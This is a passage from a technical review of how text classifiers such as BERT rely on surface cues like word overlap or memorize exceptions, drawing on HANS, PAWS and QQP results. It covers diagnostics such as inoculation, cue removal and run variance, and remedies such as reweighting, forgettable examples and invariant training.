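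Rajaee and colleagues also trained a version of BERT to rely less on what a weaker model had learned from surface features. It averaged 66.9%, only three points more than the original, with 71.6% on the cue-consistent half and 62.2% on the cue-breaking half. That makes s about 0.09 and a about 0.69. This version rarely follows the cue, but when it doesn't, it is wrong much more often than the original. These estimates are rough because they assume that the two halves are equally hard apart from the cue.

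*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) measures reliance on word overlap with the same difference in accuracy, which it calls the HEUR score. All of its diagnostic examples have high overlap, as do those in HANS. On such a test, a classifier that always answers "duplicate" gets the same score as one that follows the overlap. Duplicates with few shared words separate the two, because only the first gets them right. BERT's errors on SNLI do change with overlap in this way. It answers "implies" too often when overlap is complete and too rarely when overlap is low.

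### Rewording a training pair

A common way to test for memorization is to reword a training example and check whether the classifier still gets it right. When the task is to detect duplicate questions, rewording one question usually also reduces the words it shares with the other, so the classifier may change its answer either because it memorized the original wording or because it relies on word overlap.

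Suppose the training set contains two pairs of questions. In the first, "How do I move from Canada to Australia?" is paired with "How do I move from Australia to Canada?", which is not a duplicate. In the second, the same question is paired with "How can I move from Canada to Australia?", which is a duplicate. The table shows what happens when a tester rewords both questions of a pair in the same way, or only the second one. The last column gives the answer from the earlier overlap rule, with its threshold of 0.7.

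| Training pair | Rewording | Overlap before and after | Correct label | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not duplicate | "Emigrate" replaces "move" in both questions | 1.00, 1.00 | not duplicate | duplicate |
| Not duplicate | Second question becomes "I live in Australia and want to settle in Canada. What should I do?" | 1.00, 0.50 | not duplicate | not duplicate |
| Duplicate | "Emigrate" replaces "move" in both questions | 0.88, 0.88 | duplicate | duplicate |
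| Duplicate | Second question becomes "I live in Canada and want to settle in Australia. What should I do?" | 0.88, 0.50 | duplicate | not duplicate |

A classifier may have memorized the first pair as an exception and otherwise rely on word overlap. If the tester replaces "move" in both questions, the pair no longer matches the memorized one and the classifier wrongly answers "duplicate", which exposes the memorization. If the tester rewrites only the second question, the low overlap leads the classifier to the right answer, so it passes the test without using the meaning of either question.

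With the duplicate pair, the tester can make the opposite mistake and take a shortcut for memorization. A pure overlap rule has memorized nothing, but it fails when rewriting the second question lowers the overlap. The test works only if the rewrite keeps the overlap the same, and it works best on cue-breaking pairs, where the cue can't supply the right answer.

The new wording might also be harder in itself, for example because "emigrate" is a rarer word than "move". Testers can check this by making the same change in pairs that the classifier never trained on. If accuracy falls by 40 points on the training pairs and by 5 points on the new ones, only about 35 points of the fall can be due to memorization.

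### Harder items, wrong labels and missing abilities

Even a well-designed comparison can give a low score for reasons other than a shortcut. The cue-breaking examples might be harder, their labels might be wrong, or the classifier might be unable to represent the difference that determines the correct label.

HANS is harder than MNLI for people. The 95 crowd workers whom McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested averaged 76% on HANS, while an earlier study had found 92% on MNLI among workers from the same site. Three linguists who hadn't seen HANS before averaged 97%. The crowd workers were right 75% of the time when the premise implied the hypothesis and 77% when it didn't, so the difficulty made them less accurate on both kinds of example, whereas the models failed on only one.

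Difficulty probably matters more for PAWS. Tu and colleagues found that the longer sentence in each pair averages 20.7 words in PAWS and 9.2 in HANS. PAWS sentences also have more complicated grammar, and accuracy on PAWS fell as length and complexity rose. When the researchers fine-tuned models on about 12,000 examples from each set, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. Some of BERT's errors on PAWS would therefore be likely even in a classifier with no shortcut, but difficulty would not explain a score below 50%.

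Wrong labels can't easily explain such a score either. If a share e of the labels in a two-label test is wrong at random, and the classifier's true accuracy is t, its measured accuracy m satisfies

m − 0.5 = (t − 0.5)(1 − 2e)

Random mistakes in the labels pull every score toward 50%. With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect classifier scores 90% on cue-breaking examples, and one that relies only on the shortcut scores 10%. More than half of the labels would have to be wrong to push a good classifier below 50%. If the mistakes aren't random, the true accuracy can exceed the measured accuracy by at most the share of wrong labels, which happens when every mistake falls on a pair the classifier judged correctly. With 5% of the labels wrong, BERT's true accuracy on PAWS could be at most 38.5%, compared with the measured 33.5%.

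A missing ability is harder to rule out. A model that cannot represent word order must give "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" the same answer, whatever its training data. Its errors look the same as those of a model that could have used word order but didn't.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen argue that BERT belongs to the second group. It got 0% on HANS examples that swap subject and object, although another researcher had found that the same pretrained model was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. They doubt that fine-tuning on MNLI removed this knowledge. It is more direct to give the model some examples and see whether it can learn from them.

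### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a method for this. Researchers first train a model on the original dataset and measure its accuracy on the original test set and on the challenge set. They then train it further on a small number of challenge examples, stopping when its score on the original development data hasn't improved for five epochs. Finally, they measure its accuracy again on the original test set and on challenge examples that weren't used in the extra training.

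There are three main outcomes:

- **Outcome 1:** The gap closes and the original score holds up. The model could do the task, but its training data had too few examples of this kind.
- **Outcome 2:** Neither score changes much. The model seems unable to learn what the challenge set requires, at least from so few examples.
- **Outcome 3:** The original score falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because they have different proportions of labels or because one contains a cue that the other lacks.

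Liu and colleagues applied the method to five inference challenge sets and one for reading comprehension. Each row below covers one set and describes one or both of the two models they tested on it.

| Challenge set | How the examples differ | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | ESIM closed over 90% of the gap with 100 examples | 1 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | ESIM closed over 90% of the gap with 100 examples | 1 |
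| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Little change in either model | 2 |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change in either model | 2 |
| Numerical reasoning | Sentences about quantities | ESIM closed the gap with 100 examples but did much worse on the original test | 3 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence added to the passage | BiDAF closed over 60% of the gap with 400 examples but lost 7% on the original test | 3 |

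A hundred examples are less than 0.03% of MNLI's training set, so the models can't have needed much new knowledge to pass the first two tests. But they may not have learned anything about overlap or negation, because the added phrases are always the same and a model can pass by learning to ignore them.

Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn arithmetic from so few numerical examples, and found that three simple rules correctly labeled more than 80% of the set. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled "neutral". *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) also discusses the concern that inoculated models may overfit to artifacts in the challenge set.

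The second outcome can also be misleading. ESIM's accuracy on the length-mismatch set was only 2.5% lower than on the original test, so there was little gap to close. The method also works poorly if most of the challenge examples have the same label, because the model can improve by giving that label every time.

Larger experiments fit the same scheme. When Zhang and colleagues added PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT had the first outcome and the bag-of-words model had the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen retrained their models on MNLI plus 30,000 new HANS-like examples. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. DecAtt, which ignores word order, still failed the HANS examples that depend on it, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

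The researchers left some templates out of the extra training to check whether BERT had only learned the templates. BERT did well on some of the omitted ones, such as sentences that begin with an adverb. But when they left out the passive sentences that imply the hypothesis, BERT got 0% of those right. The training data still contained many passive sentences that don't imply the hypothesis, and BERT had probably learned that a passive premise never does. The extra training meant to fix one shortcut had produced another, which a test on the familiar templates would have missed.

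A model can also improve on a challenge set while losing accuracy on other data. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied inoculation to RoBERTa on the task of judging whether a table supports a sentence. With 100 to 300 edited examples, the model improved on the edited test sets but got worse on the original ones. This is the third outcome, although the researchers had expected a good model to do well on both.

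### Removing a suspected cue

Another approach removes the cue from the text without changing the classifier. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole process, from finding possible cues to testing whether a classifier uses them.

A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. For MNLI, it proposed 625. After removing duplicates and faulty code, the researchers kept the patterns that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in another, then selected ten of them. For each pattern, they checked whether the classifier gave the label the pattern predicts unusually often on examples where the pattern was present but that label was wrong.

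For each remaining pattern, GPT-4o edits examples so that the pattern disappears while the correct label stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. The result is the average change in the probability that the classifier gives to the label the cue predicts:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

The researchers count a cue as used if this probability falls by more than three points on average and the fall is statistically significant. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, and the result was the same in all three training runs. The table shows six of the cues. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The changes are in percentage points and appear to be for BERT.

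| Cue | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Change in probability | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | implies | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| More than half of the words shared | implies | 3.18 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| Opposite absolute terms, such as "all" and "none" | contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | yes | no |
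| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradicts | 3.35 | −6.7 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a cue can strongly predict the label without the classifier using it. That can happen, but this cue is a weak example. Its average change was larger than that of the cue above it, which passed. Only 1% of the contradictions contain it, so it may have failed because there were too few examples for a significant result.

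Some edits may also have changed the correct label. In a sample of 100 edits that the automatic check had accepted, 94 kept it. If the other 6% changed it, even a perfect classifier's average probability for the original label could fall by up to six points, which is close to the smallest changes in the table. But RoBERTa's probability fell by less than three points for the cues that only BERT used, so faulty edits probably didn't contribute the full six points.

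An edit also changes more than its target. GPT-4o has to rewrite most of one sentence to leave only two shared words in a long pair, so the largest effect in the table comes from one of the heaviest edits. The method also removes several cues at once when they occur in the same example. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat Δp as an upper limit on the effect of any one cue. If the edited examples come from the training set, memorization could also explain part of the fall, as with the reworded duplicates. Rewording the text equally heavily while keeping the cue would be a useful comparison.

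As a check, the researchers applied the method to film reviews, where it found cues such as "superb" and "worst". Removing them while keeping the sentiment changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average, presumably because the replacement words carried the same sentiment. None of the 13 cues they could test counted as used. This result comes from a single training run, and the method can't find cues that are hard to write as code, such as a topic or a writing style.

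### Variation between training runs

All these tests describe one trained classifier, but runs can differ, as with the 100 BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned on MNLI. On ordinary test data, any two of those models agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on 526. Their accuracy on HANS, in percent, was much less uniform:

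| HANS examples | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words, cue-consistent | 93 | 96 | 98 |
| Shared words, cue-breaking | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Unbroken stretch, cue-breaking | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Complete clause, cue-breaking | 3 | 13 | 24 |

A researcher who trained only one model might have found 5% on the second row and concluded that BERT ignores word order, or found 55% and concluded that it had partly learned to use word order. With passive sentences, though, no run got more than 4% right. A failure that appears in every run probably comes from the training data or the model's design. If it appears in only some runs, it depends partly on chance.

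BERT's scores seem to vary less on PAWS than on HANS. In five runs, Tu and colleagues found an average of 36.1% on PAWS with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with 3.4 points on HANS. The larger version of RoBERTa varied more on PAWS, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Five runs may also be too few to reveal less common outcomes. Juneja and colleagues used the same PAWS pairs to distinguish clusters among their QQP classifiers.

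Some of the variation in accuracy between runs is noise from the test set, since two equally good classifiers will get different examples right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates this noise by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC (the MSRP news paraphrases). The smaller BERT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was only 0.21 points. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of its variation came from real differences in accuracy.

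### Sampling error and related edits

BERT's 33.5% on PAWS has a standard error of √(0.335 × 0.665/677), or 1.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 37%. That overlaps with the estimated 26% to 31% for always answering "duplicate", so we can't conclude from this test that BERT recognized any of the non-duplicates by more than luck.

This formula assumes that each test pair is a separate draw. Edits of the same source text are not, because a classifier that gets one wrong will often get the others wrong too. If there are m edits of each source and the correlation between their results is ρ, then n examples are worth only

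n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the Quora part of PAWS, the program kept only the best word swap of each question, so the problem should be small. The Wikipedia part combines swapped and back-translated versions of the same sentence into several pairs. If its 8,000 test pairs came in groups of four with a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth 3,200 independent pairs. The margin of error on BERT's 90.4% after training on PAWS would then be 1.0 points instead of 0.6.

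The effect is much larger for HANS, where 1,000 examples share each template. In the 100-run study, the average accuracy on cue-breaking examples with shared words was 28%. If the 5,000 examples were independent, the standard error for a classifier with that score would be 0.6 points. But they come from five templates, with average accuracies of 1%, 19%, 33%, 41% and 45%. If these templates were a random sample of all the constructions that break the cue, the standard error would be about 8 points. Writing another 1,000 sentences from each template would barely reduce it, while adding five new templates would reduce it to roughly 6 points.

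## Can a model fail in both ways at once, and do the same remedies help?

A classifier can fail in both ways at once if it uses a surface cue as a shortcut on most examples and overfits by memorizing the ones that contradict it. It then gets every training example right without having learned the intended concept. The invented classifier that did both in the four-cell comparison is an example.

Most studies of how shortcut learning and overfitting arise together use photographs or simulated data, because researchers can control the shortcut cue more easily there. The evidence from text is mainly about remedies.

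### Model size and the cost of memorizing exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained classifiers of many sizes on two image datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the label is whether the person is blond and the cue is gender, since very few of the men are blond. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the cue is the background.

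The researchers divided each collection into four groups, one for each combination of label and cue. They multiplied each example's loss by 1/p, where p is its group's share of the training data, so an example from a group that makes up 1% of the data got a weight of 100. They then recorded each model's error rate, in percent, on the group where it did worst.

| Data and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
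|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| CelebA, networks large enough to fit all the training data | 0 | over 60 |
| Waterbirds, model with 90 features | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Waterbirds, models large enough to fit all the training data | 0 | 42.4 at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so the large ones would have looked better on an ordinary test. The experiment shows that a large model can cancel the benefit of the weights by memorizing the heavily weighted exceptions. It doesn't show that small models avoid shortcuts, because models of every size did badly on their worst group without the weights.

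To find out which properties of the data matter, Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 examples. Each had 100 numbers that carried information about the label, with random noise added, and 100 much less noisy numbers that carried information about a cue. The cue agreed with the label in 90% of the examples. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the error of the largest models levelled off at about 55%. When they replaced the cue with pure noise, large models did best.

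Large models also did best when the cue agreed with the label only half the time. They did worse as this share, called the majority fraction, rose. Small models beat large ones only when the numbers encoding the cue were no noisier than those encoding the label.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that a model large enough to fit every training example tends toward the solution that requires the least memorizing. Suppose a cue gives the wrong label for 100 of 1,000 training examples, and the intended feature is noisy and gives the wrong label for 200. Following the cue then leaves fewer exceptions to memorize. If the cue were wrong for 500 examples, or the intended feature for only 50, following the intended feature would leave fewer exceptions.

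They prove a version of this for a linear classifier that has some extra inputs unique to each example. Among all the sets of weights that fit the training data, training approaches the one with the smallest squared size. For constants a, b and c, this size is

with the cue: at most a + b × (number of exceptions)

with the intended feature: at least c × (number of training examples)

If exceptions are rare enough, relying on the cue needs smaller weights. The theorem guarantees an error of at least two thirds on the worst group, but it assumes at most one exception in about 2,000 examples, far fewer than in the simulation.

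The argument may apply to QQP because its labels don't always match whether the two questions mean the same thing. The relabeller in Dadashov and colleagues' project disagreed with about one label in six. If half of those disputed labels are wrong, a classifier that judged meaning perfectly would still have to memorize about 8% of the training pairs to fit every label.

However, larger text classifiers have often done better on cue-breaking tests. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* reports that, after training on QQP, the small and large versions of BERT scored 34.5% and 36.0% on PAWS. The two versions of XLNet, another pretrained model, scored 37.1% and 48.4%. These results are a reason not to assume that a smaller language model would rely less on shortcuts. They don't contradict the results for images, because the researchers didn't weight the training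 examples and trained for only three epochs, probably too few to memorize most exceptions.

### What happens when a model can't memorize

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, used a simulation to separate the effect of the cue from the effect of memorizing. Each example has a core feature that depends on the label and a cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 50% of the time in the test. The cue is on a larger scale, so the model learns it faster. The researchers compared two versions of the data:

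- **Without example-specific features.** The model first learned the cue and got the cue-consistent examples right. The remaining errors then pushed it toward the core feature, and it ended up classifying new examples of both kinds correctly.
- **With example-specific features.** Each example also had many random numbers of its own. The model again learned the cue first, but then used these numbers to memorize the exceptions. Its training loss fell to zero, and it got new cue-breaking examples wrong.

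The loss explains the difference. An exception that the model gets wrong has a high loss, so training pushes the parameters toward anything that would lower it. Once the model has memorized the exception, the loss is close to zero, and the exception does little to push the model toward the core feature. Bayat and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier's answers on new examples approach the correct labels when there are no example-specific features, and approach the labels suggested by the cue when there are.

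They conclude that a misleading cue doesn't always cause poor generalization by itself. This holds in their simulation only because the core feature can account for every training label and training continues until it does. Text classifiers rarely meet either condition, because labels contain mistakes and developers stop training early. Almost every question also has some unusual combination of words that a network could use to memorize it, so the version of the simulation with example-specific features is probably closer to QQP.

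### Where networks store the exceptions

In photographs, memorized exceptions seem to depend on a small part of the network. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds without weighting the groups. Its accuracy, in percent, was:

| Group | Training | Test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 97.3 | 97.0 | 0.4 |
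| Water birds on water | 97.6 | 96.3 | 1.4 |
| Land birds on water | 47.8 | 35.7 | 12.2 |
| Water birds on land | 69.6 | 57.0 | 12.7 |

The network misclassified more than half of its training photographs of land birds on water, so it was far from memorizing all the exceptions. It struggled with them mostly because it relied on the background. The difference of about 12 points between training and test accuracy is a rough measure of how much memorizing added.

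You and colleagues then looked for the neurons (here, channels of an image filter) with the largest effect on each group's loss and set up to three of them to zero. Training accuracy changed by up to 12.0 points for the birds on unusual backgrounds and by at most 2.2 points for the others.

You et al. found that damaging a network lowered its training accuracy on exceptions, while its test accuracy on exceptions stayed fairly stable. This fits memorization better than the explanation that any damage might change more answers on exceptions because the network is less certain about them. If uncertainty were the cause, the same damage should also change the network's answers on new exceptions.

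In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) tested whether the memorizing also does harm. For each of 100 CelebA photographs from the rarest group, blond men, they removed the most influential neurons one at a time until the network's answer changed. They had to remove fewer neurons than for photographs from the other groups. In about three quarters of cases, removing those neurons also improved the network's worst-group accuracy on new photographs. So memorizing exceptions seems to interfere with classifying new ones, at least in this network.

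### Do remedies for overfitting reduce shortcuts?

Regularization limits how closely a model can fit its training data, for example by penalizing large weights, and early stopping limits how long it trains. Either could keep the invented classifier that both overfits and relies on a shortcut from memorizing the exceptions. Its training score would fall from 100% to 90% while its test score stayed at 90%. The generalization gap would disappear, but the classifier would be no better at labelling new pairs.

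Regularization can help more when developers also give extra weight to the exceptions to the shortcut. In Sagawa and colleagues' image experiments, stronger regularization lowered the worst-group error of large models trained with this weighting, though it raised their average error. If regularization keeps a model from memorizing a heavily weighted exception, the loss stays high until the model learns a feature that classifies the exception correctly. Without the extra weight, a few errors on exceptions add little to the loss, so the model can keep using the shortcut.

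Nanfack and Belilovsky designed a form of regularization for this problem. In one layer of the network, all examples share some of the neurons, and each training example also gets a random subset of the rest. These extra neurons give the network a place to memorize, and the researchers switch them off for testing. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 75.6%. In a text experiment with BERT on MNLI, where the cue was whether a pair contained a negation, it rose from 66.4% to 70.3%. The size of that gain is uncertain because the scores had a standard deviation of more than two points over three runs.

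Tänzer and colleagues found that stopping BERT early keeps it from memorizing wrong labels. But it may also keep BERT from learning from correctly labelled exceptions, which BERT was slow to fit in Tu and colleagues' experiments. In the simulation without example-specific features, stopping too soon would clearly do harm, because the model would still be following the cue. For text, the result stated in the title of *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* is another reason not to stop early.

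More data of the same kind reduces overfitting, but it doesn't change the share of examples that contradict the shortcut. The PAWS training pairs that trained BERT to use word order included roughly 8,000 non-duplicates. In QQP, about one pair in 2,000 is a non-duplicate with matching words, so Quora would have needed to release some 16 million pairs to supply as many.

With images, discarding data worked better than keeping all of it and weighting the examples. Sagawa and colleagues randomly removed CelebA photographs until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of them. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the photographs with weighted examples, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. Removing examples that fit the shortcut raises the proportion of exceptions to it in the dataset. Weighting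 doesn't change that proportion, and a large enough linear classifier learns the same decision rule with or without it.

### How much do a few exceptions help?

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, measured how useful exceptions to a cue are in text data by removing them from training. They grouped QQP pairs by how a trained model represented them, then treated a pair as cue-breaking if its label was the less common one in its group. This method works without anyone naming the cue, but it probably also picks up mislabeled pairs. The cue-consistent pairs made up 82% of the training data. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy (%) after training on different parts of QQP.

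| Training data | Ordinary QQP test | Cue-breaking QQP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 92.0 | 73.5 |
| Random 82% | 91.6 | 71.8 |
| Cue-consistent 82% | 88.3 | 31.3 |

The 88.3% figure is an average over three ways of choosing the cue-consistent pairs. Adding the missing 18% of the data raised accuracy on the cue-breaking pairs by 1.7 points when the missing data was a random sample and by 42.2 points when it consisted of exceptions. The random comparison rules out training set size as the explanation for the larger gain.

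Across QQP and three inference datasets, putting back a fifth of the exceptions (about 13,000 pairs in QQP) recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Adding more helped much less, and even putting back 70% of the exceptions didn't restore the original accuracy. Reif and Schwartz conclude that models can generalize from a few exceptions but use additional ones inefficiently.

Tu and colleagues had already proposed that pretrained models do better on tests such as HANS because they generalize better from the few exceptions in their training data. However, their BERT models trained on QQP didn't do well on PAWS, even though QQP includes a few non-duplicate pairs with matching words. A few exceptions can therefore be enough to keep a model from relying on some cues, but not all of them.

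### Training again on forgettable examples

*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* proposes a way to give exceptions more weight without knowing the cue. The researchers call a training example forgettable if a model gets it right and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right. They used simple models to find these examples because a powerful model memorizes too many of the exceptions. A bag-of-words model trained on QQP for five epochs had 71,116 forgettable pairs out of 384,348.

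Word overlap, the share of all the words in a pair that appear in both questions, no longer predicts the label among the forgettable pairs. It averages 0.51 for duplicates and 0.34 for non-duplicates in the full training set, but 0.48 and 0.49 among the forgettable pairs. The researchers trained each pretrained model on all of QQP for three epochs, then on only the forgettable pairs for another three with smaller parameter changes. The table shows accuracy, in percent, before and after the second round.

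| Model | QQP before | QQP after | PAWS before | PAWS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, small | 90.9 | 89.0 | 34.5 | 48.8 |
| BERT, large | 91.2 | 88.3 | 36.0 | 54.4 |
| XLNet, small | 90.9 | 88.2 | 37.1 | 55.2 |
| XLNet, large | 89.2 | 87.8 | 48.4 | 65.2 |

None of the models trained on PAWS pairs, so the gains of 14 to 18 points came from exceptions already in QQP. But a model that always answered "not duplicate" would still score higher on PAWS. Some of the gain may come from a change in threshold. On HANS, BERT could already separate most examples of the two kinds before the second round, but only with a threshold far above 0.5. The second round moved the best threshold back to about 0.5. The researchers don't report the same check for PAWS.

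They checked whether extra training alone could explain the gain, but only on MNLI. A second round of training on 63,390 random examples raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 62.9% to 63.6%, while the same number of forgettable examples raised it to 70.5%. The forgettable examples didn't improve accuracy on several other challenge sets, probably because the bag-of-words model had not relied on the cues those sets test.

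Some forgettable examples are mislabeled, which may explain part of the lost accuracy on QQP. This makes the remedies for overfitting and shortcuts conflict. Tänzer and colleagues used high loss to find wrong labels, which a developer would want to remove. The forgettable-examples method trains more on similar examples, because the ones a simple model gets wrong include exceptions to its shortcuts. Somebody has to read the examples to know which to remove and which to train on more.

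### Reweighting without group labels

Other methods also use a model's mistakes to find exceptions. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model normally, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Bayat and colleagues train two networks on different halves of the data and use each to predict the labels of the other half. They then adjust the loss so that badly predicted examples count more in the final training. Because neither network trained on the examples it predicts, it can't get an exception right by having memorized it.

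Bayat and colleagues' method raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 67.9% to 74.6%, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 79.4%. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.5% to 74.0%. To get these results, the researchers chose between versions of the model using validation data labeled for the cue. Without those labels, the gain was 5.1 points on MNLI but only 0.9 on CivilComments.

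JTT seems to depend on those labels even more. On the worst MNLI group, it scored 72.6% in Bayat and colleagues' comparison, which used validation labels. In the comparison reported by Nanfack and Belilovsky, which didn't use them, it scored only 65.1%, below the 66.4% for ordinary training. The experimental settings may differ in other ways, but JTT is less useful for finding unknown exceptions if its developers need known ones to tune it.

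Reweighting also needs some training examples that break the cue. When Reif and Schwartz applied a reweighting method to the part of QQP that follows the cue, accuracy on pairs that break it rose only from 31.3% to 33.1%.

### Training on counterfactual edits

Developers can instead write new examples in which the shortcut fails. Kaushik and colleagues' counterfactual revisions are texts edited so that their labels change. When a dataset includes both the originals and the revisions, any cue that the edits leave alone appears equally often with each label, so it should not help a model trained on that dataset predict the label.

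The results have been mixed. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared models trained with the revisions to models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data. The revisions did not improve generalization and sometimes made the models less robust on challenge examples.

Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, blame a lack of variety in the edits. A model learns to rely on the features that the editors changed but may neglect other useful features. For example, if every label-changing edit to a duplicate question swapped two place names, a classifier could learn to check the order of names and still miss the change from "adult" to "kid". The edits can also strengthen existing cues.

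### Invariant training

Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across several sets of training data, called environments. The usual version minimizes

Σ [Rₑ + λ(dRₑ/dw)²]

where the sum runs over the environments and Rₑ is the loss in environment e. The number w multiplies all the classifier's outputs before they become probabilities, and the derivative is taken at w = 1. If making the classifier more or less confident would lower the loss in some environment, the derivative there isn't zero and the classifier pays a penalty. The size of λ sets how much this matters.

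Suppose word overlap gives the right label for 70% of the pairs in one environment and 90% in another. A classifier that predicts from overlap with a confidence of 0.8 is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so it is penalized in both. It would not be penalized at that confidence if it used a feature that is right 80% of the time in each environment.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, 2026) compared invariant risk minimization (IRM) with ordinary training on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They created cues in three ways, mostly by inserting words, and reversed each cue's link to the label in the shifted test. IRM beat ordinary training on the shifted test in all nine combinations of dataset and cue type, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on test data from the same distribution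 as the training set. On book reviews with one inserted cue, IRM raised accuracy on the shifted test from 11.7% to 67.2% and lowered it on the same-distribution test from 81.4% to 75.8%.

They also used a natural cue, the association between gender and profession in short biographies. For ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy on the shifted test from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, though, accuracy reached only 47.1%, still worse than guessing.

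A strong penalty can make a model rely less on a shortcut but also lower its accuracy on text without the shortcut. In another test, the researchers inserted the names of two actors into film reviews, one mostly into positive reviews and the other mostly into negative ones. With ordinary training, accuracy was 87.0% when a name appeared with its usual label and 57.4% when it appeared with the opposite label. A strong penalty changed these figures to 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on reviews with no inserted name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

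These experiments provide little evidence about classifiers that also memorize. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on its output, and that layer had far fewer parameters than there were training texts. A fully fine-tuned network could memorize each environment's exceptions. Its loss and the penalty would then be close to zero in every environment, even if it still used the cue on new examples.

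IRM also requires environments in which the strength of the cue differs. Grunenwald and colleagues review earlier studies that found no consistent benefit from natural divisions of the data, such as the genres in MNLI. Those studies found better results when researchers built the environments around a known cue. For duplicate questions, developers could combine data from websites that chose their pairs differently, as long as the sites used the same definition of a duplicate.

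### Is the response to a remedy evidence of the cause?

A classifier that improves after a remedy for shortcuts did not necessarily have a shortcut. Many remedies affect more than one failure, and the improvement may have some other cause. Inoculation by fine-tuning is a careful way to diagnose a failure from how the model responds to a remedy.

Nanfack and Belilovsky's method targets memorization, but it improves accuracy on cue-breaking examples. Someone who saw only that improvement might conclude that the classifier had only overfitted, when the cue also played a part. Conversely, training on forgettable examples can raise a PAWS score by making the classifier answer "not duplicate" more often, even if it has learned nothing new about word order.

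A lack of improvement is even harder to interpret, because it doesn't rule out a shortcut. Weighting the exceptions failed to remove the shortcut in Sagawa and colleagues' large networks because the networks memorized those examples, and it failed to remove the shortcut on the cue-consistent part of QQP because there were few exceptions to weight.

A model's response to a remedy is more informative when researchers compare the remedy with a control. The strongest examples here are the random 82% of QQP and the second round of training on random MNLI examples, which show that the type of example mattered and not just the amount of training. Developers of a duplicate detector could train one copy on extra non-duplicates with matching words and another on the same number of random pairs. They would then test both copies on new non-duplicates with matching words from a different source, and on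 new duplicates with equally high overlap. If only the first copy improves on the non-duplicates, and it still recognizes the duplicates, a shortcut probably caused the original errors.

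## Does the distinction hold for prompted language models?

A developer can also get a duplicate detector without training one, by describing the task to a large language model in a prompt. Such a model has been trained to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, and usually also to follow instructions. The prompt might contain a pair of questions and an instruction to answer yes or no to whether they have the same meaning. In few-shot prompting, or in-context learning, the prompt also includes a few labelled examples, while in zero-shot prompting it includes none. Neither method changes the model's parameters.

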